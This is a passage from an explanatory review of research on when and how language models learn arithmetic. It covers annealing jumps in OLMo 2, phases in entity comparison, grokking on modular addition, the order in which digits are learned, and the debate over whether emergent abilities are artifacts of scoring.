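Pythia also learned the sixth-grade skill, powers, out of school order, becoming proficient at it while still below 30% on most skills from earlier grades. This is probably because the training text matters as much as difficulty. Among the finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, ranked 15th overall but third on powers, and Llemma 7B, trained for mathematics, ranked 18th overall but fifth on powers.

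Models with nearly equal overall scores can have very different skills. Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 scored 62% and 63% on the whole test, but when asked which of two fractions was larger, phi-2 was right 90% of the time and Gemma 7B only 19%. The two models therefore probably learned the skills in different orders. Models may appear to follow the school curriculum partly because small numbers and simple sums are common in ordinary text as well as easy.

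### From 2% to 37%

OLMo 2 1B shows the steepest rise in accuracy in these studies. In their study of circuit reuse, Li and Subramani recorded the model's accuracy at ten checkpoints. Eight are from the main stage of training, which lasts about 4 trillion tokens. The other two are from separate annealing runs, which each continue from the main stage for about 51 billion tokens.

The test had 500 problems with two-digit numbers, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Accuracy stayed near chance for most of the main stage, then rose from 2% to 37% during annealing. The margins of error are 1.3 and 4.3 points, respectively, so noise can't explain the increase.

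The annealing stage is only 1.3% as long as the main stage, so accuracy rose quickly compared with the whole run. But the stage still covers 51 billion tokens, slightly more than Pythia-6.9B took to become good at some sums. Without intermediate checkpoints from the annealing runs, we can't tell whether accuracy climbed steadily over all 51 billion tokens or jumped within the first billion.

Annealing changes both the data and the learning rate. Li and Subramani think the data are the likely cause of the gain, because annealing mixtures emphasize material that resembles the tests. The lower learning rate could also have contributed, since smaller updates are less likely to disrupt what the model has already learned. A run that lowered the learning rate but kept the original web data would show how much of the gain depends on the new data.

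At the same time, accuracy rose from 27% to 60% on easy multiple-choice science questions and from 38% to 98% on questions about the color of an object described in the prompt. The color questions require only finding the right object and choosing the matching letter, with no outside knowledge or calculation. The large gain on them suggests that the model was learning how to respond to test questions in general, which may also explain part of its improvement on addition problems.

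Accuracy depends heavily on the test. Kadlčík and colleagues, using their own set of problems, found that OLMo 2 1B gets 78% of additions right. On Li and Subramani's problems, the five finished models from other developers scored between 80% and 100%. So 37% is a large improvement on 2%, but it is still far below the scores of other small models.

The model's internal workings had changed much earlier. For the checkpoint series, Li and Subramani measured the reuse of whole attention heads and MLP layers, counting only those important for at least 95% of a task's problems. They could measure reuse even when the model answered incorrectly, because their method scores a component by its effect on the probability of the right answer.

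In the first 32 billion tokens, these widely shared components made up between 44% and 67% of a typical problem's circuit, depending on the task. For addition, the share was 7% to 19% from 399 billion tokens until the end of the main stage. Most of the decline happened between 76 and 399 billion tokens. That interval is longer than Pythia's entire training, so the decline could have been slow or fast.

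Addition accuracy barely changed during this large internal change. It did rise during annealing, but the notable changes in reuse that Li and Subramani describe for that period were in two other tasks. Neither pattern supports the idea that a model adds accurately as soon as its addition circuit forms. But their measure tracks only whether different problems depend on the same components, and a circuit can become more accurate without any change in how much the problems share components.

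### Does a jump caused by new data count as emergence?

The jump in OLMo 2 1B clearly counts under the definition Liu and colleagues use, provided the threshold is between 2% and 37%. The definition applies regardless of what caused the jump.

Accuracy rose on several tasks after Ai2 changed the data partway through the run, so the jump wasn't emergent in the common sense of appearing unexpectedly while training simply continued. If Ai2 had started annealing after 2 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, the jump would probably have come 2 trillion tokens earlier. Its timing therefore depends on the training schedule, and we can infer little from it about how long a model of this size needs to learn addition.

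The jump may even be gradual when measured against how much text the model has seen that helps it learn arithmetic. Suppose, using invented percentages, that such text makes up 0.1% of the main stage and 10% of the annealing stage. Multiplying each percentage by the length of its stage gives the total amount of helpful text in that stage.

| Stage | All tokens | Share that helps with arithmetic | Helpful tokens |
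|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 4,000 billion | 0.1% | 4 billion |
| Annealing | 51 billion | 10% | 5.1 billion |

Accuracy would appear to rise vertically on a chart against all tokens, because the annealing stage would be a thin strip at the right-hand edge. If the chart counted only helpful tokens, that stage would take up more than half the width, and the rise could be a gentle slope.

The jump in the annealing runs shows that a 1-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal of arithmetic with a different schedule and different text. Without those runs, a researcher might conclude that the model was too small to learn, because it still couldn't add two-digit numbers after the 4 trillion tokens of the main stage.

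Data can also affect when an ability appears even if the data mixture stays the same throughout training. To show this, researchers need to train several models that differ only in their data, each on a fixed mixture.

### How much relevant text does a model need?

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. Their models had to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. The training experiments used three numerical properties: a country's area, its economic output (GDP) and a person's year of birth. To answer correctly, a model has to recall two quantities and compare them, but it doesn't have to calculate a new number, so the task is closer to the "greater-than" test with years than to a sum.

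A model might also answer without comparing the countries' sizes, by picking the country that appears more often in its training text or always picking the one that comes first in the question. France and Brazil separate the possible strategies well because Brazil is about 15 times as large, but France appears about three times as often in the OLMo 2 training data. France also comes first in the question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

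To identify the strategy in use at each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the model's choices:

probability of choosing the first entity = σ(*a* × log(*f*₁/*f*₂) + *b* × log(*v*₁/*v*₂) + *c*)

Here *f* is how often each entity has appeared in the training text so far, *v* is its true area, GDP or birth year, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant *c* captures a preference for the first or last position, because the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They then removed one term at a time. If the formula became much worse at predicting the model's choices without the frequency term, frequency was important to those choices.

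In one study, researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of natural text mixed with artificial sentences that state the result of a comparison. The share of these sentences ranged from 0% to 1%, and the researchers trained each model three times from different random starting points. When the models compared country areas, the share determined which strategies became dominant and when.

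| Share of comparison sentences | Choosing by frequency | Choosing by position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peaks at step 200 | Continues to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Peaks at step 200 | Continues to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Peaks at step 200 | For a short period | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Peaks at step 200 | No separate phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

Including ten times as many relevant sentences made the correct strategy appear at least 1,500 steps earlier and eliminated one of the phases. With too few relevant sentences, the model never learned to compare. These results are better examples of emergence over training than the jump in OLMo 2 1B, because each model's training mixture stayed the same throughout.

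The models may have memorized some of the comparisons, since the main experiments used the same entities in training and testing. Chan and colleagues tested for this separately by leaving a fifth of the pairs out of the artificial sentences.

In ordinary text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. When Chan and colleagues selected text in which countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also evened out the artificial sentences, it nearly disappeared, and the correct strategy appeared earliest and influenced the model's choices most. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, which complicates the result. For example, a collection with fewer mentions of the United States contains less American politics.

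### Are the phases sudden?

Chan and colleagues label each checkpoint with the strategy whose term matters most to the formula, so the label switches abruptly even when the strategies change slowly. If the importance of position falls from 8 to 7, 6 and 5 while that of the true value rises from 3 to 5, 7 and 9, the label switches between the second and third checkpoints, though neither number changes by more than 2 at a time. With 0.1% comparison sentences, the importance of the true value rose steadily after it appeared. A "phase" here is a period in which one strategy has the most influence, and the change from one phase to the next can be gradual.

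Accuracy alone would be a poor guide to these phases. The frequency and area of countries have a correlation of 0.62 when both are on logarithmic scales. If both roughly follow a bell curve on those scales, a model that always picked the more common country would choose the larger one about 71% of the time. A model that always picked the first country would be right exactly half the time, because each pair appears in both orders. Accuracy could therefore fall from 71% to 50% as a model moved from the first strategy to the second, then rise again as it learned to compare areas. Someone watching only accuracy might mistake the fall for noise, or think the model had lost an ability to compare areas that it had not yet learned.

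In the comparison task, frequency matters most at the very beginning of training and then fades, although its effect never disappears completely. This seems to contradict the Pythia results, where frequency has a visible effect on arithmetic only after step 65,000. The format of the two tests probably explains much of the difference. In the comparison task, the model always picks one of two countries, so a preference for familiar names affects its answers from the start. A model that has to produce a sum can get almost every answer wrong, in which case its accuracy can't differ much between common and rare numbers.

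Chan and colleagues also tested 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo 2 models, using three versions of the prompt. These models had no artificial comparison sentences in their training data. The strategies appeared in the same order as in the small models, but not every model reached the last strategy.

| Model | When correct comparison of country areas appeared |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Never |
| OLMo 2 7B | Never |
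| OLMo 2 13B | At about 1 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 32B | At about 400 billion tokens |

The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart up to step 10,000, and then the gaps grow in proportion to the amount of training. Around 1 trillion tokens, neighboring checkpoints are probably a few hundred billion tokens apart. The table is therefore good evidence that the largest model learned the task first, but not of how quickly any model learned it.

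The analysis also concentrates on the main stage of training, so "never" means only that the smaller models didn't learn to compare areas during that stage. OLMo 2 1B hadn't learned two-digit addition by then either, but it improved greatly during annealing. The smaller models might also have learned to compare areas if they had been trained on more relevant text.

The main lesson for arithmetic is that an ability can appear earlier with a larger share of relevant data, as in the small models, or with more parameters, as in the OLMo 2 family. Chan and colleagues caution that models may not go through the same phases on other kinds of task. Arithmetic also has no obvious equivalent of choosing the first option, since the answer to a sum usually isn't one of the numbers in the question.

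### Models whose data keep changing

Developers now change the training mixture more often, which makes the timing of arithmetic gains harder to interpret. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents an open 7.4-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy and its partner institute. The team released intermediate checkpoints, data and training code. The finished model is far stronger than Pythia and scores 97.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

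The first stage of its pretraining uses about 1 trillion tokens. The second uses 3.2 trillion, with a larger share of mathematics and code and a new category of reasoning text. Three shorter stages, totaling 600 billion tokens, then add denser reasoning material and longer documents. If accuracy on arithmetic rises steeply just after 1 trillion or 4.2 trillion tokens, the change of data will be the first explanation to test.

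The data change even within the first stage. The team sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary, so the model starts with easier documents. They mixed in mathematics and code separately, without sorting them this way, because complicated wording turned out to be a poor sign of difficult reasoning.

In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, this schedule reduced the loss on mathematical text from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte, where lower values mean better prediction. The gain is small, but it shows that the order of the training data, not just the amount, can affect how well a model learns mathematics.

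Pythia's training data mixture stays the same throughout, so a sudden rise in its accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the model's learning rather than to a change in the data.

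## Why does arithmetic appear suddenly in small models trained on nothing else?

The best evidence that arithmetic ability can appear suddenly comes from small models trained only on sums. For thousands of steps, some of these models answer every training problem correctly but get almost every new problem wrong, then learn to answer the new ones in a much shorter time. Researchers call this grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the first report of it to a 2022 experiment with a two-layer transformer.

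The delay and the jump in grokking seem to have different causes. In the experiments that separate them, the delay comes from repeating a small set of problems, but learning can still happen in sharp steps when nearly every problem is new.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 90 is 150, so the answer is 37.

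There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. The team trained the model on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training problems. The model quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished model adds. It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, like the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. It does this with five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over the 113 numbers. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score:

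score(*c*) = cos 14θ + cos 35θ + cos 41θ + cos 42θ + cos 52θ, where θ = 2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The correct answer therefore gets 1 from every wave. A wrong answer can come close on some of the waves but not on all of them. These are the scores for 60 + 90 if every wave has equal weight:

| Possible answer | 14 turns | 35 turns | 41 turns | 42 turns | 52 turns | Total |
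|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this procedure is stronger than the evidence for any of the mechanisms in pretrained models. Scores of this form account for 95% of the variation in the model's logits. Removing any one of the five waves made the model clearly worse, and removing everything except the five lowered its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found the trigonometric identities in the MLP neurons, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J.

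### What happened before the jump?

Because the team knew the finished procedure, they could look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed even when accuracy hasn't changed. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five waves are kept in its logits, so it falls as the procedure starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on training problems when the five waves are removed. It stays low if the model has memorized the answers, and rises as the model starts to rely on the procedure instead.

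| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The model learned the procedure over about 8,000 epochs, during which its test results barely changed. It kept getting new problems wrong because the memorized answers were still adding noise to its logits, until cleanup removed that noise. When the researchers filtered out everything except the five waves, accuracy improved earlier than it did without the filter.

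So even this textbook case of sudden learning is only partly sudden, although some of the internal changes were fast too. During cleanup, the overall size of the weights fell sharply, and the number representations quickly became concentrated on a few waves.

Restricted loss improves only if the five waves produce better answers, whereas the share of final heuristic neurons in Pythia has to reach 100% at the last checkpoint.

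However, both methods rely on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. In four repeat runs, each model used three or four waves, and the waves differed between models. Nanda and colleagues mention a version of excluded loss that checks all 56 possible waves, but a researcher would still have to expect waves before using it. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

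### Why is there a delay?

The delay depends on how much of the problem space the model trains on. Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the 12,769 problems in the training set:

| Share used for training | Number of problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | About 1,300 or 2,600 | No generalization in 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | About 3,800 to 6,400 | Grokking, sooner with more data |
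| 60% or more | At least 7,700 | Immediate generalization |

Their tentative explanation is that memorizing requires larger weights with each extra problem, while the trigonometric procedure requires the same weights for any number of problems. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes large weights hard to maintain. It therefore favors memorizing when there are few problems and favors the procedure from the start when there are many. Grokking happens in between, when the model can memorize quickly but weight decay favors the procedure in the long run.

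*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more developed version of this idea, which Varma and colleagues published in 2023. In their account, a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, and weight decay favors whichever is more efficient. They predicted two new effects and confirmed them in experiments. In "ungrokking", a model that has learned to generalize loses that ability when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops short of perfect accuracy.

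Weight decay or a similar constraint was necessary in the modular addition experiments. Without one, the model memorized the training problems and showed no sign of building the procedure. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking at rates of 20% and 50%, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

Grokking also happens only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. When the team replaced 113 with 401, the model generalized at once if it trained on 20% or 30% of the problems, and never did if it trained on 5% or 10%. None of these settings produced a delayed jump. The 10% set contained about 16,000 problems, more than exist in total for 113, so the size of the training set alone doesn't determine the outcome.

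### Do sharp steps disappear with fresh problems?

Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, with new random numbers at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so the model almost never saw the same sum twice and couldn't benefit from memorizing. Its performance on training problems and new ones improved together. When they restricted it to 700 sums, grokking returned. Two other tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out one unusual token, also produced grokking with 512 examples but not with unlimited data.

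Even with unlimited data, the model learned in steps. The loss on each of the answer's six digits, counting a possible leading zero, fell sharply at a different time. One digit began to improve around step 150 and another around step 270. The second drop isn't visible in the average loss because it overlaps with the first.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that sharp steps in learning are natural when a mechanism has parts that depend on one another. Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths *x* and *y*, and its benefit to the model is *x* × *y*. The benefit of improving *x* is then proportional to *y*. If both strengths are 0.01, a small improvement in either helps very little. Once both reach 0.5, the same improvement helps 50 times as much, so learning speeds up as the circuit nears completion.

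This hypothesis would explain why a model might learn a single procedure more suddenly than a bag of heuristics, in which each neuron is useful on its own.

### Which digit comes first?

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether learning one part of a sum depends on learning another. They trained models with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each digit was a separate token.

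The school method starts with the units, because they determine what to carry into the tens. The models learned in the opposite order, from the thousands digit down to the units. Zhao and colleagues then reversed the answers in the training data, so the model had to write the units first. It still learned the thousands digit first, and the transitions between digits became sharper.

The researchers attribute the order to how well a single input digit predicts the answer. If the first number is in the 900s, the total is more likely to be large, so the model can start learning to predict the thousands digit immediately. One number's units digit doesn't help predict the answer's final digit by itself, because the other three numbers make every final digit equally likely. It helps once the model can partly predict the carry. For example, if one number ends in 9 and the units column carries nothing,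 the answer must end in 9.

To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Most of the lower digits then stayed near chance, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have disrupted learning in some other way, so they also trained a model on the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. That model got each of the other three digits wrong about 90% of the time throughout training, no better than guessing.

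This is good evidence that models must learn some parts of arithmetic before others. In the reversed format, sharp drops in the overall loss coincided with the model learning individual digits. But the order varies by operation. When the models multiplied a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the answer's digits from both ends toward the middle.

Learning a new skill can also temporarily disrupt an old one. When the model had to say which of two four-digit numbers was larger, it first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, it got worse at this while learning when to answer that the numbers were equal, and later recovered.

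When an answer is a single token, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B produce all its digits at once, so the digit-by-digit pattern can't occur in them in the same form.

### A slower rise with worked solutions

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* reports a large rise in accuracy that took much longer. The model had 86 million parameters and trained on 90,000 problems, less than 5% of the possible problems using the four operations and numbers of up to three digits. Every example included a worked solution in Indonesian, based on a teaching method that goes from left to right. To add 47 and 85, the method first adds 4 and 8 to get 12, then 7 and 5 to get another 12. The second 12 leaves a 2 and carries a 1, which turns the first 12 into 13 and gives 132.

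Accuracy on new problems rose from under 10% to about 60% during a middle phase of training, between roughly steps 3,000 and 12,500, and finished above 80%.

The model had learned how the steps fit together before this rise. The researchers showed this by blocking its attention to earlier parts of its own solution. Even while accuracy was still low, blocking a part that the next calculation needed did more damage than blocking an irrelevant one. Most of the remaining errors were in small sums such as 7 + 5, where a single mistake could spoil the final answer. Accuracy improved as these mistakes became rarer.

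The model trained only on arithmetic and never had more than 90,000 examples, yet its improvement was spread over about 9,500 steps. That is a distinct phase of learning rather than a jump, so training only on arithmetic doesn't always make the ability appear suddenly. This model is only loosely comparable with the others, because it could write down intermediate results and they had to give the answer directly.

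### Nine digits smoothly, three digits by luck

Fu and colleagues trained much larger models, Transformers with 300 million parameters, on addition alone. Each run started from random weights and used 3 billion tokens. The team tried two optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates), with two random seeds for each.

With numbers of up to nine digits, accuracy on both training problems and new problems rose smoothly to nearly 100% under both optimizers. With numbers of up to three digits, the outcome varied. These problems were sums with totals up to 999, about 500,000 in all, and the model went through them roughly 1,000 times. Under the AdamW optimizer, one of two random seeds led to grokking, with test accuracy jumping at 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, after at least 500 passes through the data. With the other seed, the model never fully learned the training problems and stayed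 at chance on new ones.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model splits numbers into tokens. Every number up to 999 is one token, so a nine-digit number takes three. To add 123,456,789 and 987,654,321, the model has to work out each group:

- 789 + 321 = 1,110, so the last group is 110, with 1 to carry.
- 456 + 654 + 1 = 1,111, so the middle group is 111, with 1 to carry.
- 123 + 987 + 1 = 1,111, which gives 1,111,111,110 in total.

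Each three-digit group of a sum is a problem in addition modulo 1,000, plus 1 when there is a carry. Like addition modulo 113, this favors circular representations of numbers, in which 999 is next to 0. Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so a model can fit them in many ways, and the seed and the optimizer determine which one it learns.

Another experiment supports the link between tokens and representations. The team trained models on six-digit addition, changing only how the numbers were split into tokens. The model that split them into three-digit groups developed representations from which the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read, but the model that stored most of them as single tokens did not.

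Wrapping around isn't enough by itself, though. The model developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 when the numbers were written in base 15, but none when they were written in base 16. Fu and colleagues think this is because arithmetic in base 10 or 15 can be split into smaller independent problems. In base 10, a digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together identify it, whereas 16 has no such pair of factors.

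Tokenization explains the shape of the accuracy curves less well, because the amount of repetition also differed. Most of the longer sums were new to the model, while each three-digit sum came up about 1,000 times. The five-digit experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows that repetition can produce grokking without a change in tokenization. Training on a small, repeated set of nine-digit sums would help separate the two explanations.

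The smooth nine-digit curve may also hide brief jumps. In the five-digit experiment, predictions of individual digits improved within the first few hundred training steps, and changes that short could be hard to see on a chart covering 3 billion tokens.

### What is different about ordinary pretraining?

Repetition is the difference with the best experimental support. The Pythia models went through their data at most about one and a half times, so memorizing a particular long sum would help them little. This should remove most of the delay in grokking. Small sums are an exception, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and easy ones such as 2 + 2 must appear many times. A pretrained model could memorize those and still need a more general method for the rest, but no experiment here tests whether this happens.

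Fresh data also doesn't guarantee smooth learning, since models trained on it still learn five-digit addition in separate steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the smooth growth of readable remainders to the variety of ordinary text, but they didn't test whether less variety would make the growth sudden.

Regularization, such as weight decay or dropout, clearly affects how models learn modular addition, but its role in pretraining is conjecture. Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 1, while Fu and colleagues used 0.01 for their language models. Weak weight decay could slow the removal of memorized answers, but if sums rarely repeat in the training data, a model may have few to remove.

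Training on many tasks at once may matter too. A model trained only on addition has to learn every part of its mechanism from addition problems. A language model can learn to copy numbers and represent their remainders from other text, so it may have fewer parts left to learn when it starts on sums. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that ordinary text helped their models learn long additions faster later. But that experiment measured how fast the models learned, not how suddenly, and none of the addition experiments described here varied the number of other tasks.

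If sums are scarce in the training text, a sharp step could look gradual. Suppose a model trained only on addition learns one part of the skill in 100 steps. If sums make up 0.1% of a language model's text, and learning depends only on how many sums it has processed, the same improvement would take 100,000 steps, which is most of a Pythia run. Chan and colleagues showed that the share of relevant text affects when a model learns to compare quantities, but none of these studies has tested this for sums and measured how steep the rise is.

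### Has anyone found grokking in pretraining?

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stable. They compared memorization with the model's scores on mathematics, programming and two kinds of factual or commonsense question.

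They report "local grokking", in which different groups of training texts reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on similar test questions jumped later. They did not find that the model memorized most of its data at one point and later improved on most test questions. Mathematics and programming scores improved only after the model had memorized many more texts than the other subjects required.

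The jumps are weak evidence of sudden learning because the team grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began answering them correctly every time. Each group's accuracy therefore has to reach 100% at its checkpoint, even if accuracy across all questions rises steadily. The test scores also come from copies of the checkpoints that were trained further to follow instructions, so they don't measure pretraining alone.

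Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise this second objection in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They also criticize Li and colleagues for defining grokking by training loss without a separate set of unseen examples. Their own study covers grammar, testing whether models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, up to step 2,000.

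The team split the test sentences by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In all five types of grammar in the main analysis, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The team left out a sixth type, which qualified for the study but showed no delay. As a check, they also tried random splits of the same sizes, which rarely produced such long delays.

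This is the better evidence that a form of delayed generalization occurs in pretraining. Still, phrases that appear word for word in the text may be easier because they contain more common words, and random divisions can't rule that out. The study also measures a delay between two groups, which could occur even if accuracy on both rises gradually. Muckatira and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, but their approach could be adapted to compare sums that appear in the training text alongside their answers with sums that don't.

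## Can steady internal change look like a sudden jump?

A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can make slow progress look abrupt. Since 2023, researchers have argued over how much of the emergence reported in large language models comes from such tests, with arithmetic as a central example. Most of this debate compares models of different scales, but the same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

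### The arithmetic results that started the dispute

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and extrapolating from those models could not have predicted it. One of their main examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in each prompt.

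"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots arithmetic accuracy against training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ calculations, in the model with 68 billion parameters. The threshold for the same problems was therefore about five times higher for LaMDA than for GPT-3.

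Where a jump appears also depends on which model sizes the developer trained. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 13 times the size of the next one. Only the largest model could add four- and five-digit numbers, but this ability could have started to develop anywhere in that gap.

Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed several sets of simple arithmetic problems as improving smoothly with model size. They listed "multistep arithmetic" as beyond every model of the time. Arithmetic and mathematics had a lower share of emergent tasks than they had expected.

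They also checked whether their scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks where LaMDA showed emergence, including one called "modified arithmetic", they measured the loss on the correct answer. The loss fell even among models that got nearly every problem wrong, so these models were making progress that did not show up in the usual score. On the arithmetic task, the loss curve also bent at the model size where correct answers began to appear.

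In a second check, they tried scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one. Performance still jumped on all three tasks, whichever score they used. They concluded that exact-match scoring is at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, especially since emergence also occurs on multiple-choice tests.

### Five digits, all or nothing

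In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly while its score jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits, each a separate token, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all five right is *p*⁵.

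| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact match | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Per-digit accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong digits falls by a constant amount. Exact match, however, gains 5 points at the top of the table and 26 at the bottom.

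The general version starts from the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with *N* parameters and an answer of *L* tokens, Schaeffer and colleagues write:

- loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is positive and *α* is negative
- *p* = *e*^(−loss)
- exact match ≈ *p*^*L*
- token edit distance ≈ *L* × (1 − *p*)

Token edit distance is the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It falls in proportion to the error rate, so it shouldn't jump unless the error rate changes suddenly.

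Small tests make the effect worse. If *p* is 0.3, exact match on five digits is 0.24%, and the model has a 78% chance of getting no answers right on a test with 100 problems. With 10,000 problems, it would get about 24 right. A curve that starts just above zero can therefore look flat on a small test.

This reasoning also weakens the partial-credit check, because BLEU and ROUGE aren't smooth scores. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it also counts matching runs of four words.

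The assumption that digits are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. The small models in *Shattered Compositionality*, for example, learned the digits of a sum one after another. Suppose a model always gets the first three digits of a four-digit answer right and guesses the last at random. It gets 77.5% of digits right, so the formula predicts an exact match of 36%, but the actual exact match is 10%. If the model then suddenly learned the last digit, exact match would jump from 10% to 100%. The average number of wrong digits would fall only from 0.9 to 0, which is easy to mistake for a small improvement.

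### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, again with two worked examples. When answers had four or five digits, exact match jumped between the smaller and larger models, but token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved smoothly.

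They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

These tests are good evidence that the scoring affects the shape of the curve, because only the scoring changed. They are weaker evidence that the ability itself grows smoothly. The curve has only four points, and the two largest models, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, differ in size by a factor of 26, so the curve could miss an abrupt change between them.

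Token edit distance is also a poor measure of how well a model adds. If the correct sum is 5,000, an answer of 4,999 is off by 1 but has a distance of 4, while 5,900 is off by 900 and has a distance of 1. A model can also improve its score without doing any arithmetic, by learning to stop after four digits instead of ten. A ten-digit answer has a distance of at least 6, while a four-digit answer has a distance of at most 4. Some of the smooth improvement might therefore reflect better-formed answers, though this can't explain why exact match also rose above chance.

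Schaeffer and colleagues also looked beyond arithmetic, at the emergent abilities that researchers had already identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the correct option is the most probable. The significance of this figure depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, because widely used scores would account for many of these abilities anyway.

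Researchers have also deliberately created apparent jumps by changing how they score a task. A family of image-recognition networks improved smoothly at reading single handwritten digits, but the improvement looked sudden when a network got credit only for reading a whole group of digits correctly.

In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, stating that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages and that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

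### Steady heuristics, sudden answers

The five-digit calculation doesn't apply directly to the best evidence about heuristics, because Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B produce the answer to "226 - 68 =" as a single token. *L* is therefore 1, and exact match is *p*. But converting logits into probabilities can similarly make steady internal growth look sudden.

In this invented example, a model chooses among 1,000 possible answers. The 999 wrong ones all have a logit of 0, and each heuristic adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct one. With *n* heuristics, the probability of the correct answer is

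*p* = *e*^(0.5*n*) / (*e*^(0.5*n*) + 999)

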